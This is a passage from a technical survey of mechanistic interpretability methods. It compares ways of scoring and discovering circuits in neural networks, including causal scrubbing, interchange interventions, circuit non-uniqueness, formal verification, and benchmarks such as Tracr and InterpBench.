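In the Mary and John sentence, suppose researchers claim that certain heads pass on only the position where the repeated name first appeared. Causal scrubbing would replace those heads' output with output from a sentence about other people, with the repeated name in the same position. This should weaken the preference for Mary somewhat, because Wang and colleagues found that these heads also pass on the name itself, although the position matters more.

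Redwood Research scores an explanation by how much of the network's performance survives. The normal network scores 100 percent, and 0 percent is the result when the correct answers are shuffled. Redwood tested three claims about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Two pairs of these claims scored 88 and 84 percent, but all three together scored 72 percent. Redwood also studied induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by predicting B after "A B … A". The usual simple account of them recovered 35 percent of performance, while a more detailed one recovered 86 percent.

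Such percentages are hard to compare because a more specific explanation permits more replacements and so has more chances to fail. An explanation that treated the whole network as one step would score 100 percent. A high score can also be misleading. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a component detects. If an explanation omits parts that restrain the behaviour, scrubbing them can improve performance and offset the performance lost to other mistakes in the explanation.

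One of the method's authors later wrote in the comments that it had been a mistake to think they knew what the percentages meant. The author suggested using the score to search for explanations, but judging the result by whether people could use it, for example to construct inputs that fool the model. The author still considered the score the most reasonable available measure of how much an explanation covers, and thought its use was limited partly because it makes explanations look bad.

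### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing uses the explanation only to decide which signals are interchangeable. Geiger and colleagues describe a test in which researchers also intervene on the explanation itself. They write the explanation as a small causal model and match each of its variables to a part of the network. The explanation is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable and intervening on its matching part have corresponding effects.

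Mueller and colleagues illustrate the test with addition. A person adding 17 and 25 by hand adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes down the 2 and carries the 1. The tens digit is then 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42. Suppose researchers think a language model also carries the 1, and that they have found the features that store it. They take a second problem, 30 + 47, which has no carry. In the hand-written model, they keep the problem 17 + 25 but set the carry to its value from the second problem, 0. This changes the tens digit to 3 and the answer to 32.

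They then make the same change in the language model, using an interchange intervention. They run the model on 30 + 47, copy the supposed carry features and insert them into a run on 17 + 25. An answer of 32 supports the explanation, even though it is the wrong answer to both problems. If the model still answers 42, changing those features was not enough to change the carry. If it answers 77, the features contain much more than the carry.

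Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such experiments in which the explanation and the network give the same output. It depends heavily on the choice of problems. With 12 + 13 in place of 17 + 25, the carry is 0 in both problems, so the expected answer is 25 with or without the intervention. Features unrelated to addition would pass. If 80 out of 100 pairs were like this, irrelevant features could score 80 percent. Mueller and colleagues warn that simple ways of sampling pairs can leave out the crucial cases. They also discard examples that the model answers wrongly, so their IIA scores don't cover its mistakes.

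Researchers can run every possible experiment on a small enough network. Geiger and colleagues built one by hand that takes four shapes in two pairs and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their explanation of the network has one variable for whether each pair matches. Each shape can be one of three, so there are 81 inputs. That gives 6,561 combinations when one input supplies a replacement value for another, and 531,441 when two inputs do. The explanation and the network gave the same output in every case.

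When a network was trained on this task instead, its weights gave no hint of the algorithm. The algorithm could still be matched to the network, but this required learning a rotation of the activations because each variable was spread over several neurons. The result therefore depends on the learned rotation as well as on the network.

### Checking the internal steps

IIA and causal scrubbing both judge an explanation by the network's final output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should also compare the internal steps directly. Its approach comes from program analysis, where engineers often study a program by replacing its exact values with simpler ones.

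The researcher splits the network and the explanation into the same number of steps and supplies two translations for each. One, $\alpha_i$, turns the network's activations after step $i$ into the explanation's symbols. The other, $\gamma_i$, turns symbols back into activations. The explanation must then satisfy four axioms:

- **Prefix equivalence:** running the explanation from the beginning to step $i$ gives the same symbols as translating the network's activations at that step.
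- **Component equivalence:** the same holds when step $i$ of the explanation starts from a translation of the network's real state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** replacing the network's first $i$ steps with the explanation's leaves the final output unchanged.
- **Component replaceability:** replacing only step $i$ leaves the final output unchanged.

No useful explanation is perfect, so each axiom has to hold only with a probability of at least $1 - \epsilon$. For prefix equivalence, if $t_{1:i}$ is the first $i$ steps of the network and $h_{1:i}$ those of the explanation, the condition is

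$$\Pr_x\left[\alpha_i(t_{1:i}(x)) = h_{1:i}(\alpha_0(x))\right] \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

Researchers estimate $\epsilon$ by counting failures on test inputs. They need to test whole sequences as well as single steps because errors can build up. If each of 20 steps fails on 5 percent of inputs, the step-by-step results alone don't guarantee that the sequence is right on any input.

Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a small transformer trained to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula had ten conditions, such as "$x_0$ or not $x_2$", and up to five variables. The model was right 99.76 percent of the time. They concluded that its first layer reads the conditions, 34 neurons in the second layer check various combinations of true and false values, and the model outputs "yes" if any of these neurons is active enough.

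The researchers had two accounts of the 34 neurons. In the simple account, a neuron is active if the formula is true under at least one combination from a certain list. The other account used decision trees, which also allowed some combinations to make a neuron less active. The simple account got the pattern of active neurons wrong on about 31 percent of formulas, compared with 18 percent for the trees. But when the researchers inserted the predicted patterns into the network, those from the simple account changed the final answer on 0.3 percent of formulas, compared with 1.3 percent for those from the trees. A test of outputs alone would therefore have favoured the simple account, even though it described the neurons less well.

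The results also depend on the translations. For the first layer, $\epsilon$ was close to zero if "$x_0$ or $x_1$" counted as the same condition as "$x_1$ or $x_0$", but 0.85 if the order mattered. When inserting predicted patterns, the researchers had to set active neurons to an arbitrary high value. Without this amplification, patterns from the simple account changed 13 percent of the answers and patterns from the trees changed 25 percent.

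Palumbo and colleagues faced a similar choice with an older explanation of a network that does modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock). The explanation's internal steps matched the network's perfectly when they treated two states as equal if both had the same effect on later steps. When they instead rounded the values of one step to one decimal place, the match failed on every input. The first rule ignores differences that don't affect the answer, but they acknowledge that it also makes the check on internal steps less informative. They consider their axioms necessary for a valid explanation, but perhaps not sufficient.

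### What each score can miss

| Score | Standard of comparison | Errors that can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | A list of true edges, at one cutoff | Mistakes in the list; the loss of an edge that matters more than others |
| AUROC | A list of true edges, at all cutoffs | Mistakes in the list; low precision when true edges are rare |
| Faithfulness | The full network's average behaviour | Missing backup parts; surplus edges; errors on single prompts that cancel out |
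| Completeness | The full network after the same removals | Gaps that appear only after removals nobody tried |
| Minimality | The circuit with and without one part | Missing parts; parts that matter only after unusual removals |
| CPR | Strong performance at many circuit sizes | Missing parts that restrain the behaviour |
| CMD | The full network's behaviour at many circuit sizes | Errors on single prompts that cancel out; poor results at very small sizes |
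| Causal scrubbing | Normal performance after replacements that the explanation permits | Confusion between features that occur together; missing parts that restrain the behaviour; vague explanations |
| IIA | The explanation's output after a matching change | Wrong internal steps that lead to the right output; irrelevant features, if the pairs are badly chosen |
| Four axioms | The network's internal states and outputs, as translated | Differences that the translations discard; explanations that people can't understand |

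## What theory says about whether one circuit is the true one

Suppose two paths in a network each detect that a name occurs twice, and a later component switches on if it receives a signal from path A, path B or both. Engineers call such a component an OR gate. Both paths are active on the Mary and John sentence, so removing one of them has no effect:

| Paths left in place | Signal from A | Signal from B | Output of the gate |
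|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A discovery method that removes one path at a time measures zero effect for each, so it leaves both out of the circuit. Yet either path alone is perfectly faithful, like either of the two identical circuits that Wang and colleagues imagined. Recording the signals shows that both reach the gate, so the true data-flow is known. But the usual criteria give different answers about which edges to call the mechanism, since minimality favours a single path and completeness requires both.

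### Causes that ablation misses

Most causal methods in interpretability rest on the counterfactual theory of causation, and Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that they systematically miss redundant parts as a result. On that theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This definition works poorly for overdetermination, where several causes are each enough on their own. If two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, then neither counts as a cause, because the bottle would have broken without it.

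The backup heads in GPT-2 small, which contribute little until the main heads fail, are a related case that philosophers call preemption. Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination because researchers can remove the parts they have already found and see what takes over, whereas with overdetermination they have no first part to remove.

One remedy is to run the experiment in the opposite direction as well, starting from a sentence in which no name is repeated, so that both paths are off. Switching on either path alone then changes the gate's output from 0 to 1, which reveals that path. An AND gate needs both signals, so removing either one turns it off, but adding only one when both are off has no effect. Mueller therefore recommends both kinds of intervention.

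Researchers can miss signals that matter even if they test both removing and adding each one individually. For example, a component might switch on when at least two of four signals are present. Removing one signal when all four are on changes nothing, and neither does adding one when all four are off. To find these signals, researchers have to intervene on groups. GPT-2 small has 12,090 pairs of nodes and about 528 million pairs of edges, and larger groups are far more numerous. Mueller suggests greedy search, which builds up a group one part at a time, as a compromise.

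These examples show that single ablations can miss causes, but not how often they do. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of one effect usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. For example, if two heads each add 1 to Mary's lead, ablating either one lowers the lead by 1, so both are easy to find.

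Another difficulty is that causal dependence does not always carry through a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survived because he ducked, and he ducked because of the boulder, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, every edge in a circuit can be correct even if the first node has no overall effect on the output. Methods that keep only the parts that affect the output may therefore omit those that explain how an intermediate result came about.

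Mueller found an example in Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing fed into that feature. Mueller ran the same discovery method again, with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's final prediction. The new circuit included features for particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, and then increasing sequences. The network was the same both times, so the circuits differed because the researchers chose different targets.

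### Enumerating every circuit in a small network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would single out one value for it. In the equation $y = (a + b)x$, for example, measurements of $x$ and $y$ determine the sum $a + b$ but not $a$ or $b$ separately. Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable under the criteria circuit researchers use.

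They trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and tested two general strategies for explaining a network. In the "where-then-what" strategy, researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it, as Wang and colleagues did with the indirect object task. In the "what-then-where" strategy, they start with a candidate algorithm and look for parts of the network whose states match the algorithm's variables, usually with interchange interventions.

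Neither strategy led to a single answer. In a network trained on XOR, Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Using the second strategy, they found 159 perfect mappings between an algorithm and parts of the network. Ambiguity can enter at either step of each strategy. In the second, for example, several algorithms may fit the network, and one algorithm may fit it in several places. Larger networks had more valid explanations.

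Some of this ambiguity comes from the choice of task. XOR has only four possible inputs, so comparing yes-or-no outputs can distinguish at most 16 behaviours, and a circuit has a fair chance of passing by luck. A task with more inputs would be a stricter test, but the networks that perform such tasks are larger and have many more candidate circuits, so the ambiguity might not disappear.

Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. Researchers could decide they don't need a unique explanation, as long as the one they have predicts the network's behaviour and lets them control it. If they think understanding requires uniqueness, they need stricter criteria than the field now uses, or several kinds of evidence for the same explanation.

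In a series of 2026 posts on the forum LessWrong, a writer using the name unruly abstractions explored how far extra criteria can help choose between circuits. The writer also trained a tiny network on XOR and enumerated its circuits. Comparing outputs with the network's could not separate two of the best candidates, numbered 34 and 44, even on noisy inputs and inputs far outside the training data.

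*Poking and Editing the Circuits* tested circuits by changing the network's internal values. When nodes in a circuit were set to values within their normal range, circuit 34 predicted the effect on the full network slightly better than circuit 44 did. More extreme values were uninformative because the neurons saturated and almost every circuit passed. The paper also tested changes to nodes outside the circuits, which should not matter if a circuit is a full explanation. Normal values had little effect there, but extreme ones made every circuit fail.

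The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats each circuit as a single part and the rest of the network as its environment, and swaps their activations between inputs. Several circuits got perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Tests of the environment broke the tie. Circuit 34 alone came out best when the author tested whether the environment could produce the behaviour without the circuit, and whether changing the environment disrupted it.

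That result determined which nodes to include, but not which edges. Several versions of circuit 34 with the same nodes but different edges all scored the same. This is one toy network, so the ranking of the tests may not carry over to others. The example does show that interventions can rule out circuits that match the network's outputs, and that a fairly thorough set of interventions can still leave several circuits with the same score.

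### Different circuits for the same names

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for ties of this kind in GPT-2 small. Their method gives every edge a switch and trains the switches until the network still picks the right name with only a few edges on. It sets all other edges to zero, a demanding condition because the circuit has to work alone. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges.

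For the indirect object task, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the distinct edges in the two combined. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the network's 32,491 edges, so the overlap is roughly twice what chance would produce, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance.

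They conclude that the network contains several distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. But their own results don't match what two independent paths into an OR gate would produce. When they removed only the first circuit, the network chose the right name 46.2 percent of the time, no better than guessing, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's edges were still in place. Either those 96 edges are essential to the second circuit, or it works only when most of the network is inactive. In the latter case, it can do the task but may not be how the unaltered network does it.

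Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times and got circuits averaging 929 edges. Only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all 20, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence against a common core. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 edges alone were enough to pick the right name more than 90 percent of the time.

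Within those 11, the researchers found a chain of three edges that was right 86.7 percent of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to a head in the eleventh layer, and then to the output. Wang and colleagues found that this head is one of two that lower Mary's lead in the unaltered network, so the chain is unlikely to be the network's usual way of favouring Mary. The chain supplies the head with a value but no query or key, so the head can't select which words to attend to. It may lower a name's score each time the name appears in the sentence, which would lower John's score twice and Mary's once.

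When the researchers barred the search from using these three edges, it found no circuit that was right more than 80 percent of the time. It succeeded when they split the task in two, running one search on sentences that begin "Mary and John" and another on those that begin "John and Mary". They conclude that no edge is indispensable. Alternatively, the two word orders may be partly separate tasks for the network, which researchers combined because they look alike to people.

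Removing any one of the three edges from the full network left its accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to below 32 percent. An experiment that removed only one edge at a time would have missed these edges, just as it would miss the paths into an OR gate. The pattern is odd for a chain, because removing one edge should be enough to break it.

Different circuits can pass the test partly because it checks only whether one name scores higher than another. Chen and colleagues also tried a different discovery method with two training goals. When the goal was to pick the right name, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 percent. When the goal was to match the full network's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap rose to 34 percent. The stricter standard ruled out many of the alternatives, though far from all.

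The theoretical explanation is that different sets of edges can add up to the same total. If five edges add 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to Mary's lead, then the sets {5, 1}, {4, 2} and {3, 2, 1} all add 6. A large network has so many sets of edges that some very different ones are bound to have nearly equal totals, and small differences don't change which name scores higher. The argument treats the contributions as additive, which is only approximately true of a real network. The theorem also assumes the redundancy it needs to show that circuits can have little overlap, so it explains how such circuits can arise but doesn't establish how many a given network has.

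### When any algorithm fits any network

Geiger and colleagues used a learned rotation to translate a network's activations into an algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complex.

The translation still has to be reversible, so that researchers can translate an activation, change one variable and translate the result back. The proof also relies on two main properties of the network. Different inputs must produce different activations, so no information about the input is lost, and the rest of the network must be able to produce every possible output from some activation.

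To see why this is enough, suppose a hidden layer takes the values 0.13, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.94 on the four inputs to XOR. The numbers may have no obvious meaning, but each one identifies its input, so a lookup table can list the value that any variable in any algorithm would have on that input. When an experiment changes a variable, the table supplies an activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The explanation therefore passes every test, even though the table performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

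Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. Using neural networks as translations, they matched the usual algorithm for the indirect object task to untrained Pythia language models with random weights. The interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. On a simpler task with pairs of objects, earlier work had found that the first layer was easier to match than later ones, but the difference vanished when Sutter and colleagues allowed more powerful translations.

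The theorem depends on unrestricted translations, so some matches can still be informative. If researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations, most algorithms will no longer fit. This restriction is justified if the linear representation hypothesis is true, meaning that networks store information along directions in activation space. A stricter assumption is that individual neurons carry the information, in which case researchers can match variables only to separate groups of neurons.

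But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some concepts in non-linear ways. A linear translation would miss those concepts, while a more flexible one might find concepts that aren't in the network. They know of no principled way to choose how flexible the translation should be. In their experiments, the translation needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. This suggests reporting how complex a translation is alongside how well it works, and trying the same kind of translation on an untrained network as a control.

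The theorem applies to claims about what a network's states mean, not to a bare list of edges, which involves no learned translation. The edges may still be ambiguous for the other reasons, but researchers can't make an arbitrary list pass an ablation test by choosing a cleverer translation.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

If several circuits are faithful, an obvious way to choose between them is to prefer the smallest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four versions of this idea. Their example is a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six parts. Part $v_1$ computes $x_2$, parts $v_2$ and $v_3$ both compute $x_1$, and parts $v_4$ and $v_5$ both compute $x_1$ XOR $x_2$. Part $v_6$ is always 0. The network combines all six with XOR, so the duplicates cancel and the output is $x_2$.

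| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Tests needed for $n$ parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks it | $v_1$ to $v_5$ | About $\log n$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Up to about $n^2$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ | About $n$, if adding parts never breaks a faithful circuit |
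| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | $v_1$ | Exponentially many, if researchers try every subset |

For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, $\log_2 n$ is about 15 and $n^2$ is about a billion. The logarithmic method comes from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), who also proved that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable, even for simple feedforward networks. Researchers can therefore use little computation to find a circuit that is minimal in a weak sense, or use heuristics that may miss the smallest circuit.

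The example also shows that a minimal circuit need not be unique. Besides $v_2$ and $v_4$, three other pairs are subset-minimal, because $v_3$ can replace $v_2$ and $v_5$ can replace $v_4$. The smallest circuit, $v_1$, is unique, but it is a poor guide to the network's causal structure because it omits $v_2$. Removing $v_2$ from the full network changes the output whenever $x_1$ is 1.

Hadad and colleagues also describe a way to search for the smallest circuit without trying every subset. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If adding parts to a faithful circuit never breaks it, the smallest collection that includes at least one part from each blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. In the OR gate, the two paths together form a blocking set, and a circuit needs only one of them. The method would therefore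 find two smallest circuits, with no basis for preferring either.

### What can be proved about a circuit

Most tests of faithfulness use a sample of inputs and a few replacement values, so a circuit that passes could still fail on a slightly different input. Hadad and colleagues replace sampling with neural network verification, which uses mathematical bounds to prove that a network behaves a certain way on every input in a region. They join the circuit and the full network into one network, then use a verifier to try to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$.

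They prove two properties this way. Input robustness means that the circuit stays within the tolerance on every image in a small region around each sampled image, with the parts outside the circuit held at fixed values. Patching robustness means that the circuit stays within the tolerance on a fixed image when the other parts take any combination of values they could take on images in such a region. Patching robustness addresses the worry that a circuit's score depends on an arbitrary choice of replacement values.

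The researchers tested networks that classify handwritten digits, everyday objects and traffic signs, and one that processes camera images from a taxiing aircraft. Depending on the dataset, 9.5 to 46.5 percent of the circuits found by sampling were robust to changes in the input. Circuits from the new method were robust in every case and slightly larger. For the network that recognises everyday objects, the average size rose from 16.5 to 19.2 filters (small pattern detectors). Between 33 and 63 percent of ordinary circuits were robust to changes in replacement values, compared with 100 percent for the new method.

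Suppose a circuit must have both properties at once, the region for replacement values includes the region for inputs, and any mixture of two allowed sets of activations is also allowed. Then adding parts to a faithful circuit can't make it unfaithful, so a simple greedy search ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Without this guarantee, the search could stop at a circuit like $v_1, v_2, v_3$, which contains a smaller faithful one.

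These proofs are slow to compute. Finding an input-robust circuit in the network for everyday objects took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second by sampling, and a patching-robust one took about 90 minutes. The certified circuits contained between 5 and 66 neurons or filters on average. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantees also cover only the chosen regions and tolerance, and two different circuits can both have them, so a proof that a circuit is faithful near certain images doesn't show that it is the only one.

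### Several true descriptions

Some of these tied circuits are compatible, so researchers don't need to choose between them. "Path A is enough" and "path B is enough" are both true of the OR gate. They seem to conflict only if each also implies that the other path is irrelevant, which researchers can refute by removing one path and then the other. A circuit claim that specifies whether its edges are sufficient, necessary or complete is therefore much less likely to conflict with another.

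Descriptions can also differ in their level of detail. Geiger and colleagues explained their shape-matching network with one variable for each pair of shapes, but a coarser model has only the four shapes and the final answer. In their theory, both can be causal abstractions of the network, because each correctly predicts the effects of the interventions it covers. Méloux and colleagues discuss explanatory pluralism, the view that one phenomenon can have several legitimate explanations.

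This reply doesn't cover every case. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "only the first input is 1, or only the second is". Neither algorithm is a coarser version of the other, because they use different intermediate steps. If two researchers match these algorithms to the same neuron, one may expect it to be on when both inputs are 1 and the other may expect it to be off, so running the network once on that input can show who is wrong. If they match the algorithms to different neurons, the network may be computing both, and the researchers would have to remove each set of neurons, separately and together, to learn which ones the output depends on.

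## Tests on networks with a known circuit

To test discovery methods against a known circuit, researchers choose an algorithm and build a network that follows it. The test is informative only if the network resembles an ordinary one and runs the algorithm in the parts its makers intended.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

The most direct way to build a network with a known circuit is to write its weights rather than train them. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into working transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Others select certain positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

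One of their examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. In RASP it takes three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line gives 1 for every x and 0 for every other token. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the first line's values over the selected positions. On the text "x a c x", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1 and the third gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

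Tracr converts the program into a graph with one node for each operation and computes which values each operation can produce. It turns each node into an MLP or an attention head, using hand-designed blocks, and assigns these to layers so that every operation comes after the ones it depends on. Each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream. For this program, the stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`.

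The compiled network has two attention layers and two MLP layers. The first attention layer does nothing and exists only because the architecture starts with one. The first MLP layer writes `is_x`, the second attention layer averages it, and the last MLP layer does nothing. A method that selects either idle layer has therefore made a mistake. The correct circuit runs from the input through the first MLP layer and the second attention layer to the output, with a direct edge from the input to the second attention layer that carries the positions this layer needs.

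Compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction, so they have no superposition. Lindner and colleagues made two of them more realistic by training a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition. But components that did nothing before compression still do nothing afterwards, so they are easy to rule out.

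### Training a network to follow a program

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train ordinary-looking transformers to follow a prescribed circuit. Of their 86 networks, 85 follow Tracr programs, and the last follows a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the indirect object task. They give each transformer more heads than its program needs, then map each node of the program to a head or MLP layer. The unmapped parts should have no role in the task.

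The training uses the interchange interventions that other researchers use to test explanations. Suppose the base input $b$ is "x a c x" and the source input $s$ is "a a c x". If `is_x` takes its values from the source, the program outputs 0, 0, 0, 1/4 on the base input. The transformer should give the same output when researchers copy the output of its matching MLP layer from the source run into the base run. The interchange intervention loss penalises any difference:

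$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\big)$$

Here $M^H$ is the program, $M^L$ is the transformer, $V^H$ is a variable in the program, and $\Pi(V^H)$ is the part of the transformer mapped to that variable. $\mathrm{IntInv}$ is the output on $b$ when the variable or part takes the value it has on $s$.

This loss never intervenes on unmapped parts, so they can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that is supposed to compute $3x + 2$ in just one of its three nodes. The mapped node outputs $3x + 2$, the other two output $x$ and $-x$, and the network adds all three. The extra terms cancel, so the network passes every test in the loss. On the input 1, it outputs 5. But replacing the second node's output with its value on the input 4 changes the total to 5 +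 4 − 1 = 8, so that node affects the output even though the official circuit leaves it out.

To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues add a strictness loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\big)$$

Here $V^L$ is an unmapped part and $y_b$ is the correct answer on the base input. This loss penalizes the network whenever a change to an unmapped part changes its answer. A third loss rewards correct answers without interventions. Gupta and colleagues call the whole procedure strict interchange intervention training.

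The researchers checked 16 of the networks by replacing one part at a time with its value on another input. In networks trained without the strictness loss, many unmapped parts affected the output. With the loss, replacing an unmapped part almost never changed an answer, and the worst case changed 9 percent of answers. The weights also looked much more natural than those of networks compiled with Tracr. When the researchers ablated the parts that one discovery method had rejected, accuracy varied with the method's threshold much as it did in normally trained networks, with a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks.

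### How the discovery methods choose edges

Conmy and colleagues introduced automatic circuit discovery (ACDC) in 2023. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tests each incoming edge by replacing the edge's value with its value on a corrupted prompt. It measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full network's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC permanently removes the edge. With a threshold of 0.01, ACDC discards an edge whose removal raises the divergence from 0.020 to 0.024, but keeps one whose removal raises it to 0.035.

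ACDC's removals are permanent, so each test takes earlier removals into account. At an OR gate with two active inputs, ACDC removes the first one it tests and then keeps the other, so it doesn't miss both. But the circuit it finds can depend on the order of the tests, and it has to test every edge, of which the language model CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million.

Subnetwork probing instead uses gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, to learn which parts to keep. Each node gets an adjustable switch between 0 (ablated) and 1 (intact). Training adjusts all the switches together to keep task performance high and the number of active nodes low. The method then rounds each switch to 0 or 1. The original version, from 2021, looked for parts that preserved linguistic information and replaced the others with zeros. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits by training the switches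 to match the full network's predictions and using values from corrupted prompts instead of zeros. Gupta and colleagues also tested a version with a switch for every edge.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues also put switches on edges in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024). During training, these switches can take any value between 0 and 1, so an edge can carry a mixture of its normal and corrupted values. The training objective combines the KL divergence with a penalty that pushes the circuit towards a chosen size. Because each node can receive a different mixture, the program needs more memory to store all the earlier outputs separately instead of as one running total. They found that edge switches alone had trouble reaching very small circuits, so they added switches that turn off all of a node's outgoing edges at once.

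Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates the effect of every edge without removing any. It needs each node's output on the normal and corrupted prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$, and the gradient of the output measure $m$, which is the slope of $m$ with respect to each node's input:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{uv} = (z_u - z'_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \text{input}(v)}$$

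The estimate is the change in the signal multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to that signal. It is exact if the output changes linearly with the signal, but can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose Mary's lead equals the signal up to 1 and then stays flat. If the signal is 2 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, replacing the normal value with the corrupted one lowers the lead from 1 to 0. But the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP's estimate is zero.

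EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and normal states. With five evenly spaced points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the slope in this example is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives an estimate of 0.8, much closer to the true effect. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, blends the two prompts at the input and runs the rest of the network normally. Another, EAP-IG-activations, blends the internal activations one layer at a time, so it needs more compute as the number of layers grows.

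### Two compiled programs

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on five circuits, two of them from Tracr programs. One program computes the fraction of x's and the other reverses a list. They compared ACDC with subnetwork probing and an older method that ranks parts by an importance score. ACDC did poorly on both programs when the replacement values came from corrupted inputs. When the researchers used zeros instead, it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero.

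The network and the algorithm were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the replacement values. For example, information about token positions is the same on any two texts of equal length, so swapping it between them has no effect, but setting it to zero does. The edges that count as correct in a compiled network can therefore depend on the ablation.

Bhaskar and colleagues report that edge pruning also recovered the circuits for these two programs perfectly. This shows that the method can find a correct answer, but because the networks are tiny and other methods can also solve them, the tests provide little evidence about which method is better. Their other experiments used language models whose circuits nobody knows in advance. On a varied version of the indirect object task, edge pruning found circuits in GPT-2 small that were as faithful as the next-best method's but had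 2.65 times fewer edges. It also found circuits with 0.04 percent of CodeLlama-13B's edges that matched the full model's performance on a logic task. These results show that the circuits are small and faithful, but not that they contain the right edges.

### Sixteen trained networks

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of their trained networks. The tasks included counting x's, removing repeated tokens and detecting words that suggest spam. For each method they computed the AUROC, which is the chance that the method scores a true edge above a false one, and compared the results with ACDC's. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC is higher than a randomly chosen one from the other method, so 0.5 means neither has an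 advantage.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.03 | 0.541 |
| EAP-IG | 0.10 | 0.555 |

ACDC has a large advantage over EAP and node-level subnetwork probing. Its advantage over edge-level subnetwork probing is statistically significant but below the threshold for a "small" effect on the scale the researchers used. Testing 16 networks wasn't enough to tell EAP-IG and ACDC apart, which doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks.

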